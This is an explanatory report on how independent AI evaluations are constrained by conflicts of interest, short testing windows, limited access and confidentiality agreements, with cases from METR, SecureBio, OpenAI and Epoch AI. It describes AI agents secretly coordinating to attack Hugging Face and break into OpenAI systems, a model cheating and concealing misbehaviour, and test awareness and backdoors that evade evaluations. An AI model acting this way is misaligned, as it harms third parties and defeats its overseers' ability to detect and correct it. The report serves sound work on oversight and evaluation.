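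METR's policy is to weigh skill against bias, so someone with a close tie might still work on an evaluation if METR needs their expertise enough. This is reasonable in a small field, but outsiders need to know how METR applied the policy in each case. On its website, METR promises to mitigate conflicts where possible and disclose any that remain. The sentences NPR quoted don't specify how many people had close relationships, at which company, or what part they played in the work. METR could add this without naming anyone, for example by writing that one of four scorers has a partner at a certain developer and scored none of that developer's results.

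These disclosures aren't evidence that METR favoured anyone. They also shouldn't make METR look worse than an evaluator that has disclosed nothing, since that evaluator may have just as many ties.

### People who have worked on both sides

People have moved in both directions between developers and evaluators. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Tom Cunningham, an economist on METR's technical staff, also came from OpenAI. Mikita Balesni joined OpenAI after working at Apollo Research, and Tomek Korbak joined after working at Britain's AI Security Institute.

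A few careers are not enough to show how common such moves are or whether they affected any result. Such moves may also improve an evaluation, because a former employee knows which records the developer keeps and which questions its staff would rather avoid.

Share ownership adds to the shortage of unconnected experts that Robin Bloomfield described to NPR. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that many experts on the most advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it. Excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors, but including them without safeguards would create obvious conflicts of interest. Former employees can't always sell their shares quickly, because many developers are still private.

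Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford University, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can also act as evaluators. Including them would enlarge the pool of evaluators, most easily for work that doesn't require knowing how a developer operates internally. Experience inside a developer is much harder to replace in an investigation of a company's own monitoring system.

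The people proposing rules on conflicts of interest face this dilemma themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all evaluate AI models, and co-authors who used to work at OpenAI, such as Girish Sastry and Cullen O'Keefe. They know which rules would be practical, but strict rules could exclude some of them or their colleagues.

### Remedies and their cost in expertise

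| Remedy | What it can remove | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusion | Any influence the person would have had on the work | All of the person's expertise |
| Recusal | The person's vote on the question where they have a conflict | Their judgement on that question |
| Divestment | A personal gain from a higher share price | Little expertise, unless the person can't sell or refuses to |
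| Disclosure | Readers' ignorance of the tie | Little expertise, but some privacy |
| Cooling-off period | Fresh loyalties, or the prospect of an immediate job | Up-to-date knowledge, and some recruits |

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that excluding everyone who has ever had a connection to a developer would likely be "both impractical and undesirable", and favours disclosing and managing conflicts in proportion to their seriousness. This is probably right for the team as a whole, but it is less convincing for the person who makes the final decision, since an evaluator needs only one lead for each project and can be selective.

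Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no direct shares in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the audit disclose theirs. Indirect holdings are harder to handle, because an auditor may own a small stake in a developer through an index fund. They think auditors should disclose indirect conflicts but leave the detailed rules for later work.

A well-organised recusal can preserve most of a person's expertise. Stanford University's *APB Conflict of Interest Guidelines* (2024) allow a member of its biological research review panel who has a conflict to stay for a project's presentation if colleagues need information from them. The member must then leave the room for the discussion and vote, and staff record the recusal in the minutes. Similarly, an AI evaluator could let a former employee of a developer explain how its systems work and then have others score the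 results. But the former employee might still influence the scores by choosing what to explain.

Divestment removes a financial motive but not old friendships or habits of thought. It can also be expensive. Daniel Kokotajlo said he gave up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI after leaving it, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. An evaluator that required every recruit to give up equity would lose good candidates who weren't willing to do so. Disclosure costs recruits far less, but it only warns readers about a possible bias without removing it.

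A cooling-off period is a required gap before a person may move between an evaluator and a developer it evaluates. Brundage and colleagues recommend one in both directions. The gap makes people coming from a developer less useful because their knowledge goes out of date, and after two years they may know systems that the company no longer uses. If a long gap would be too restrictive, Brundage and colleagues suggest hiring recent employees as subcontractors for a narrow technical task. They acknowledge that a subcontractor could then do all the real work under the lead auditor's name, which is one reason they suggest that lead auditors sign their findings.

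American law bars an accounting firm from auditing a company for a year if one of the company's top executives previously worked on its audit for the firm. A similar rule for AI could backfire because it would penalize the evaluator, so a developer could get rid of a strict one by hiring its lead scientist. It would be safer for the developer to promise in the evaluation contract not to recruit anyone from the team until a year after the report, where employment law allows this.

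Rotating evaluators is another way to keep them from becoming too familiar with one company. Koivula and Tlaie want assessors who work with a single company to be replaced after a set period, as British rules require for auditors of listed companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that this reduces continuity, because new evaluators have to learn each developer's systems. Replacing one or two team members at a time would lose less knowledge than switching to a different organisation.

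A sensible compromise is for the evaluator to choose a lead who owns no shares in the developer and has not worked there recently, and to bring in people with closer ties to answer technical questions. The evaluator would disclose those ties and keep these people out of decisions on borderline scores.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on the developer's employees, who may fear for their jobs if they talk too freely. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had allowed to examine internal records of the attack.

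*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, recounts a story broken by the Wall Street Journal, whose sources said the three were dismissed for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three people for mishandling sensitive information, and said the misconduct went further than sharing information with an outside group.

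The researchers responded publicly on 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but had not specified what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking.

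Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, and said the stated reason for his dismissal was a pretext. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

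Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access afterwards. Her dismissal is therefore weak evidence about how OpenAI treats contact with evaluators, although she drew the same lesson from it as the other two.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and wrote that it is extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. It also told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once. OpenAI generally keeps individual employment matters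 private, which is normal and also protects employees, but outsiders therefore can't check the accusation.

Neither OpenAI nor the three researchers dispute that the company dismissed them, or that it gave the handling of information as the reason. OpenAI said the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that this work was part of its case. Nobody has established publicly what information Balesni or Korbak passed on, whether a clear rule prohibited it, or whether OpenAI would have dismissed a less critical employee for the same thing. METR might be able to answer some of these questions, but it declined to comment to NPR.

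Many outsiders believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's history. In 2024 the company reportedly fired two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, as Transformer noted at the time. That history is a reason to ask OpenAI for more detail, but it can't establish what happened in 2026.

### How fear limits what an evaluator learns

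Suppose an evaluator asks a developer for every alert that its monitoring system raised in June, and the developer hands them all over. One engineer knows that the system was switched off for nine days that month. She would mention it if she felt safe, but if she is afraid, she answers only the questions she gets. The evaluator then truthfully reports that it reviewed every alert, without knowing about the nine-day gap.

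After the dismissals, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones, CNBC reported. This is a second-hand account from someone in a dispute with the company, and nobody has measured how widespread the fear is. OpenAI says many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations and it is finalising contracts with more assessors.

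The dismissals could make employees more cautious even if they were fully justified. Employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, and the easiest response is to avoid them all. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would help both sides, since before a developer gives evaluators more access, it also needs to trust its staff to share only what it has agreed to.

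An evaluator can ask for such rules before it starts. The developer would tell its staff in writing what they may discuss, and promise not to punish anyone for an honest answer within those limits. The evaluator should choose whom to interview and speak to them without a manager present. It should also ask each of them what else to examine, because the engineer in the example might answer that question even if she wouldn't volunteer the information. For the most demanding audits, Brundage and colleagues also recommend protected channels through which employees can report that the company has withheld something.

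These checks won't reassure everyone, so the evaluator should publish how many employees it asked for interviews, how many agreed, and whether a manager or company lawyer was present.

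## Judging whether the evaluator had enough time and access

Even an evaluator with no financial or personal ties to the developer can reach a wrong conclusion if the developer gives it the wrong version of the model or too little time to test it. Anyone judging an evaluation should therefore find out what the evaluator asked for as well as what it got, because a refused request may explain a gap in the results.

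### What to ask for

| Question for the evaluator | Wrong conclusion that a missing or poor answer invites |
| --- | --- |
| How much notice did you get? | The evaluator chose the best tests for this model (it may only have had time to reuse old ones) |
| How many working days did you test? | The danger is absent (there may have been too few runs to find it) |
| Which version did you test, with which tools and settings? | The model can't do the task (an earlier version or a weaker set-up couldn't) |
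| Were the safeguards on, off or both? | If only on, the model lacks a dangerous skill (it may just refuse to show it). If only off, the public can easily use that skill |
| Could you read the model's reasoning? | The model behaves well (it may have recognised the test) |
| What did you learn about the training data? | A high score shows skill (the model may have seen the answers) |
| Did you see full logs and the developer's own test results? | The model failed a task (a software tool may have broken) |
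| Which employees did you interview? | The records are complete (someone may know of a gap) |
| Did the tested model match the released one? | The results apply to the model people now use |

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access to a model in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model questions and reads its answers, sometimes along with its reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and lets the evaluator train the model further on data the evaluator supplies. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine and change the model's internal states directly.

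Black-box tests can miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, because the evaluator would have to type the trigger by luck. More information about the training data wouldn't help much. Charnock and colleagues conclude that one kind of access generally can't replace another, although it can sometimes save time. For example, if an evaluator can see that a model gives the dangerous option in a multiple-choice question a 2% probability, they don't have to estimate that probability by asking the question hundreds of times.

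Few evaluations need everything in the table. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access and basic information might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in capabilities might justify white-box access.

Logs matter for every kind of test, because a score doesn't show why a run failed. METR's (2024) testing guidance describes how a third party can read the transcripts of failed runs and check that each failure has an explanation and falls into an acceptable category. Without the transcripts, a reader can't tell whether the model failed or the test was badly configured.

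Evaluators can partly make up for missing information about training data. SecureBio keeps some questions private and regularly compares models' scores on the private and shared questions. If a model does much better on the shared questions, it may have seen them in training.

### Safeguards on, safeguards off

Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences. SecureBio tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could design sequences that would get past this screening. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version OpenAI planned to launch refused the task outright, but a variant without content filters or trained refusals set a new high score. On most attempts, the variant found a known way past a commercial screening algorithm, though the method would be inconvenient in practice.

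If SecureBio had tested only the launch version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a reader might have concluded from its refusals that the model lacked the skill. That mistake would matter because a user may find a way around the refusals.

SecureBio did not have such a variant in its earlier test of GPT-5.5. OpenAI switched off the filters that screen requests, but the model itself still refused many tasks. On a set of protein-design tasks, it refused so often that SecureBio found it hard to draw conclusions from the remaining answers. Some refusals contained partial solutions. In one task, the model said in every run that it was refusing, but it still earned some credit because it then suggested an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. Refusal rates alone would have made the model look safer than the transcripts did.

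Testing without safeguards has the opposite weakness. With the filters off, SecureBio could not tell how well GPT-5.5 would refuse dangerous requests after its release. It tested the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol only after OpenAI released the model to a limited set of trusted organisations. The model refused 66% of high-risk requests, compared with over 90% for the best models, and responded correctly to 99% of safe ones. These results came too late to inform the first release decision, but a limited release leaves time to fix the safeguards before more people get access.

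An evaluator also needs to know whether it tested the model that the developer later released. SecureBio had several versions of GPT-5.6 Sol during its assessment and reported results for one that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate". It relied on OpenAI's word for this, as most evaluators must. An easy check is to run a private set of questions on the test version and again on the public model with the same settings. A large difference in scores would show that something had changed, but the check could easily miss a small change.

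### How many days evaluators get

SecureBio had even less time with OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. NPR reports that, according to SecureBio's disclosure, OpenAI agreed to five business days of testing before the public release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and received four business days (six calendar days). In its disclosure, SecureBio compares this with AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

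SecureBio therefore had a fifth of the time that the standard suggests. A technical delay could explain the lost day as easily as a wish to limit the test, so the figures don't establish a motive. The shorter time still affects what readers can conclude, and they should ask which tests SecureBio dropped. If it kept the tests most likely to find a serious danger, it lost less than the number of days suggests.

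Astra does not seem to be an exception. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets expectations for the companies that sign it, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations.

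Dave Kasten, head of policy at the nonprofit Palisade Research, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days of notice before a public release. The time left for testing is shorter. An evaluator with ten days of notice may have seven or eight working days, in which it must also find free staff, agree on terms, set up its software and write a report. Kasten expects the problem to get worse.

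Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. Such evaluators can still use existing tests to find obvious problems. A short evaluation is therefore more convincing when it finds a danger than when it finds none.

Longer windows delay the launch, and Charnock and colleagues point out that the model may also change so much during 20 business days that the evaluator tests something quite different from the released version. A developer could reduce this problem by sharing an early version while the evaluator builds its tests and reserving the last week for the launch candidate.

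### What four days can establish

The number of days an evaluator has limits what it can conclude. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator wants to know how often an AI agent tries to break out of its test environment. The evaluator does 30 independent runs a day and never sees an attempt.

A model that never fails in *n* runs may still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails in a proportion *p* of runs, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

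| Days of testing | Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of seeing no failure if the true rate is 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 600 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 120 | 2.5% | 30% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% | 74% |

If the evaluator observes no failures in 20 days of testing, it can say with 95% confidence that the model fails in no more than about one run in 200. After four days, it can only put the limit at about one in 40. The evaluator would truthfully report "no failures observed" in both cases, but by shortening the test, the developer has weakened what the evaluator can conclude without altering any results.

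As the last column shows, if the model fails once in every 100 runs, a 20-day test will almost certainly catch at least one failure, but a four-day test has a 30% chance of catching none.

Set-up time takes up a larger share of a short window. Suppose the evaluator needs three days to connect its software to the new model. A 20-day window then leaves 17 days for 510 runs, which gives an upper bound of about 0.6%. A four-day window leaves one day for 30 runs, which gives an upper bound of 10%. By shortening the window by 80%, the developer reduces the number of runs by 94%.

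More computing power can make up for some of the lost days. If the developer lets the evaluator do 150 runs a day instead of 30, 600 runs take four days instead of 20. An investigator should ask about daily usage limits as well as the dates. But extra computing power won't give a virologist more hours to question the model or an engineer more time to design a better test.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the situations that matter. Six hundred slight variations on one prompt may provide little more information than 20 different prompts. And if the model behaves better because it recognises the test, more runs will only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for Astra that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

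### Six days inside OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much extra access can change a report. In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and contractor Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices to study the agents' behaviour.

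METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the researchers first planned to spend two days on site at the end of July. OpenAI then invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August. OpenAI paid no fee but gave them free use of its models, and METR estimates that they used about $400,000 worth in the six days. That estimate gives a rough idea of the value of free credits, which METR's funding pages leave out.

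On the first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. If they had stopped there, OpenAI's search terms would have determined which agents they studied. In its second draft, METR pointed out the gaps. OpenAI then ran a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

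METR also checked whether this larger set was complete. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It estimated that the agents in its collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any evaluator that receives a selection of records can use the same method if it has a second source to compare them with.

The additional visits also corrected mistakes. The researchers had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had given other agents hundreds of assignments.

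The researchers could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but could not question the main model involved in the attack, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented METR from rerunning the model with different instructions to find out what had caused its behaviour.

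OpenAI also chose the dates that the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. The agreed questions excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its plans to prevent another attack, and the agents' later break-in to more of OpenAI's systems. Readers can learn a lot from the report about how the agents cooperated, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

The shortage of time also affected how the researchers read the records. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which the researchers could only spot-check. One agent missed a large amount of data when making an early chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time.

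GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR did not notice it lying in its analysis but could not rule this out. A model from another company would have provided a useful second opinion, but OpenAI would have had to send confidential transcripts to a rival. OpenAI could avoid this by running a freely downloadable model on its own computers, though that model might be less capable.

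OpenAI deserves credit for reopening the investigation when METR reported gaps, since a company trying to hide something could have stopped after two days. But METR needed two more invitations to continue. An agreement could give the evaluator a right to more records whenever it can show the first set is incomplete.

### The repeat-access problem

An evaluator that needs access to a developer's next model may go easier on the current one. It might ask for fewer records, accept a narrow scope or choose gentler wording, even if the developer has never threatened to exclude it. This repeat-access problem can affect even an evaluator that the developer doesn't pay.

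In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR says its researchers were aware that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. METR made a similar disclosure in its earlier risk report. The researchers stand by their substantive conclusions, and the footnote describes their own caution rather than pressure from OpenAI.

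They said they were concerned partly for the public, because they want developers to keep allowing such investigations. This makes the problem harder to solve than if they were only protecting themselves. Suppose an evaluator is 60% sure that a developer ignored a warning. If it publishes the claim, readers learn something about one incident. If the developer then denies it access, there may be no outside investigation of the next four incidents. An evaluator could reasonably leave the claim out whether it cared only about safety or only about its own future, and a reader of the final report can't tell which was the reason.

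Developers also take a risk if they drop a respected evaluator soon after a harsh report, because journalists and customers may notice, especially if the evaluator announces that it has lost access. The threat to drop an evaluator is more credible when the evaluator is little known or bound to secrecy, or when the developer can easily replace it.

An evaluator can reduce the problem by deciding which scores would lead to which conclusions before it runs any tests, so that it can't adjust the threshold afterwards. It can also have one person negotiate access and another write the findings. The best option is to sign a contract that guarantees access to the developer's next several models before it has any results to report. The developer would then have to break the contract to punish a critical report, instead of just not inviting the evaluator back.

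### Do government institutes escape it?

Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body that doesn't need developers' money, so it is a useful test of whether public funding solves the repeat-access problem. The institute describes its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world, but Charnock and colleagues report that it had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. By the institute's own early estimate, that is too little time for even one round of automated tests.

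Apollo Research, a private evaluator, also had less than a week with that model. This suggests that Anthropic's release schedule limited both evaluators' time, and that the institute's official status did not get it more. But this is one model from one developer, and a short test is not evidence that the institute softened its findings.

A government can give developers reasons to keep working with it that a nonprofit can't. It can threaten to legislate if companies refuse to cooperate, and it may know things about weapons or hostile hackers that a developer wants to learn. But a government may also want AI companies to invest in the country, and its officials may not welcome a public dispute over one evaluation.

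An institute that relies on voluntary agreements doesn't depend on fees, but it still needs the developer's consent. If the developer refuses, the institute can complain but can't force it to hand over an unreleased model. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Such a law would remove much of evaluators' fear of losing access, if it specified precisely what developers must hand over. The European code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what this means in practice, as Charnock and colleagues point out.

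### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons to restrict some kinds of access, because the security risks grow as access deepens. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design, and that someone with white-box access might be able to reconstruct some of its parameters. Parameters are the numbers that training produces, and they are what a rival would most like to steal.

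A leaked list of requests that a filter fails to block would help attackers immediately, while a leaked training method would mainly help competitors. A malicious employee at the evaluator could also misuse a model that never refuses, for example to plan a cyberattack.

Evaluators who work with several developers may carry knowledge between them without meaning to. An engineer who has seen how one company organises its training data might reveal it to a rival just by asking an unusually well-informed question. But evaluators need several clients to avoid depending on one, so a developer that demands exclusivity to protect its secrets would make its evaluator less independent.

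Finally, giving evaluators access takes work from the developer's staff, who have to prepare special versions of the model, answer questions and supervise visitors, usually in the busy weeks before a launch.

These reasons support some limits much better than others. The risk of theft is a strong argument against sending a copy of the model to a small nonprofit, but a weak one for allowing four days of black-box access instead of 20, since the evaluator would see the same kind of information either way. Developers usually set short windows because of staff time and the cost of a later launch. An investigator should ask the developer to give its reason for each refusal separately, so that it can't use a good reason for protecting the parameters to excuse a short deadline.

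### How to share access without giving away secrets

Many of these risks have technical or contractual remedies. The simplest is to keep the model on the developer's computers and give the evaluator a restricted connection to it, which allows some grey-box and white-box tests without handing over the parameters. For sensitive documents, Charnock and colleagues suggest methods common in other industries, such as supervised reading rooms and accounts that expire automatically. A developer can also appoint one employee as the evaluator's contact to reduce the burden on other staff.

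A developer that logs everything an evaluator does on its systems can catch theft, but it can also read the test questions. Their agreement should therefore specify who may read the logs and when. For example, the developer's security team could see which files the evaluator opened, but could read the evaluator's prompts only if it had evidence of a breach.

To protect its tests, SecureBio forbids companies from training on its questions and doesn't share the solutions to its private ones. It reports only summary scores, so that a developer can't identify individual questions and improve the model's answers to them. These measures make cheating harder, but a developer that runs the model on its own servers could still see the questions.

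A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look inside, could hide the model's parameters from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer. In a typical arrangement, the developer loads its model in encrypted form and the evaluator loads its questions. Each side first checks that the enclave is running the program they agreed on. The test then runs inside the enclave, and only the agreed results come out.

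Zero-knowledge proofs can solve a narrower problem. They let a developer prove a statement mathematically without revealing the data behind it. In principle, the developer could prove that a particular version of its model produced a certain score while keeping the model secret. Adding a similar proof for the public service could also show that the released model was the one tested.

These tools are not yet practical for every evaluation. Charnock and colleagues write that the tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before developers can rely on them at scale, and that secure enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. The tools also suit automated tests better than open-ended work, because a biologist who wants to follow up a surprising answer needs to read it, and an investigator studying an incident has to see the records.

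For now, an evaluator that needs deep access usually has to work on the developer's premises or through a restricted connection, under a confidentiality agreement. Before it starts, it should ask for the test conditions in writing, including the number of days, the model versions it will get and the limits on daily use. If the developer later provides less, the evaluator can publish the difference, as SecureBio did with Astra.

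## Finding out what was kept out of the report

An evaluator can publish that its access fell short only if its agreement with the developer allows it. Information about an evaluation can be left out at five points before it reaches the public, and an omission at each point leaves different signs.

| Where information drops out | What readers may lose | Signs to look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidentiality agreement | The evaluation's existence, its terms, or results on unreleased versions | The evaluator mentions an agreement without describing its limits, or has no report on a model it would normally test |
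| Review before publication | Wording or findings that the developer disliked | The developer had to "approve" the text, and nobody explains on what grounds it could refuse |
| Redaction | Evidence, examples or whole findings | Blacked-out passages, or a conclusion that rests on "confidential information" |
| Summary in the system card | Uncertainty, failed tests and conditions | A verdict without the number of runs, the dates or the model version |
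| Choice of evaluations | Everything a particular evaluator found | The evaluator lists work that the card omits, or a regular evaluator disappears from the card |

Readers can use these signs to decide what to ask, but the signs don't prove that a developer hid bad news, since an evaluator may have been too busy to test a model.

### What a confidentiality agreement covers

OpenAI has its outside assessors sign nondisclosure agreements, and has published excerpts from its contracts with them. In one excerpt, an evaluator may publish its research if the use isn't commercial, the text contains no confidential information, and OpenAI approves it in writing. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model version that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date.

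Evaluators can therefore publish their results on the launch version more easily once it is out. But developers don't normally release the variant without safeguards, so its outputs stay confidential unless OpenAI agrees to disclose them. That variant may provide the most important evidence, as it did when SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI let SecureBio publish those results, but under terms like these, a developer could refuse.

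In another excerpt, most of the secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model several times, so the information would be more useful to historians than to customers.

An agreement can also hide the existence of an evaluation. When METR tests an unreleased model, it treats the developer's identity and the timing of the test as some of its most sensitive information. Only the researchers directly involved know these details, and they use code names. This protects the developer's launch plans, but a reader who finds no METR report on a model can't conclude that METR never tested it.

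Secrecy also makes an evaluator's involvement less reassuring. METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude took place under NDAs. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described this work as informal pilots or research collaborations and asked people not to say that it had "audited" either model.

### The hidden sponsor of FrontierMath

The case of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows how a confidentiality agreement can mislead the public even when the evaluator's work is good. FrontierMath tests capability, not safety, so no decision about a dangerous model depended on it, but a developer could put the same terms in a contract for a safety test.

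Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, when leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI presented a new model, o3, which scored just over 25%, according to Fortune (2025). In a new version of its paper released the same day, Epoch AI thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The four earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI.

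A contractor who had worked on the benchmark then complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's involvement. The mathematicians had signed NDAs to keep the problems secret. According to the summary of the post in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of them believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

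Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50 problems, which Epoch AI would keep to itself. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the benchmark and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI had asked for that permission before the November announcement but received it only ahead of the o3 launch.

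Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and wrote that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. The contract kept OpenAI's name from the public, but Epoch AI acknowledged that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, as long as it didn't name the company. It communicated this poorly, telling only some of them, so many mathematicians didn't know there was a corporate sponsor.

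None of this shows that o3's score was false. Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch AI's lead mathematician said he personally believed the result. But he said Epoch AI had not yet verified it and was still developing the problem set needed for an independent check. Besiroglu's reply had described that set as if it already existed.

Several commenters on the LessWrong post wanted the promise in writing. Others pointed out that even a written promise would leave a gap, because a company can benefit from a test without training on it. If OpenAI tested many experimental models on the problems and kept the designs that scored best, it would be tuning its models to the benchmark without breaking a promise about training data.

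Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and to publish both. It kept working with OpenAI, which had commissioned another, harder set of problems. Epoch AI now publishes a detailed list of its funders, which would make a similar omission easier to notice.

A reader could have spotted the new acknowledgement by comparing versions of the paper, but the word "support" in it might have meant money, computing power or advice. Anyone relying on a benchmark should ask who paid for it, who owns the questions and who has the answers.

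### What METR wrote about OpenAI's review

METR's reports on GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) both include a "note on independence". METR did the evaluations under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve what METR published. METR (2026) included the same note with its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

In a footnote to its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR says it had an "informal understanding" with OpenAI that OpenAI would check the report for confidential information and intellectual property, and would not judge the conclusions about risk. METR says it made no changes to its conclusions, main points or tone because of the review, and no other changes that it considered problematic. It was also free to publish anything that depended only on access that had since become public.

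However, METR added that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. It therefore asked readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". If OpenAI had broken the informal understanding, METR would have had little recourse. It is also unclear why communications staff were involved, since a company doesn't need them to identify a trade secret. They may only have been coordinating the announcement.

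There is some evidence that OpenAI kept to the understanding. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that it had detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software, and it described attempts by the model to conceal misbehaviour. If OpenAI had used its review to protect its image, it would probably have tried to remove those passages first.

Lucas Sato, a METR employee, described on LessWrong what was removed from the GPT-5 report: details and specific wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI. He wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. A list like this is useful because readers learn which parts of the argument they can't check.

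METR uses a checklist to ask a developer for facts that tests can't establish, such as whether training gave the model a reason to hide its reasoning. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers, including that OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results. METR assumed the answers were true without verifying them, so its conclusion depended partly on OpenAI's word.

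METR set an upper limit on the length of software task that, within six months, OpenAI's models might complete half the time. It measured length by how long a skilled person would need. Extending its published trend gave a worst case of 13 hours and 25 minutes, and METR chose a more cautious limit of 20 hours. It wrote that confidential information from OpenAI later made it more confident in this limit. An outsider with METR's data can repeat the trend calculation, but has to trust METR that the confidential information supports the limit.

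Readers can also check how long the developer had to negotiate changes before publication. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version of its report on 14 November and published the final version on 19 November. Five days is enough to check for secrets but leaves little time for a long negotiation over the wording. If months pass between the draft and publication, readers have reason to ask what changed.

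### Redactions that don't change the conclusion

In its 2026 report on four companies, METR stated that, apart from cases noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing "important to our conclusions". This is a strong assurance if readers trust METR, because it covers passages they can't see.

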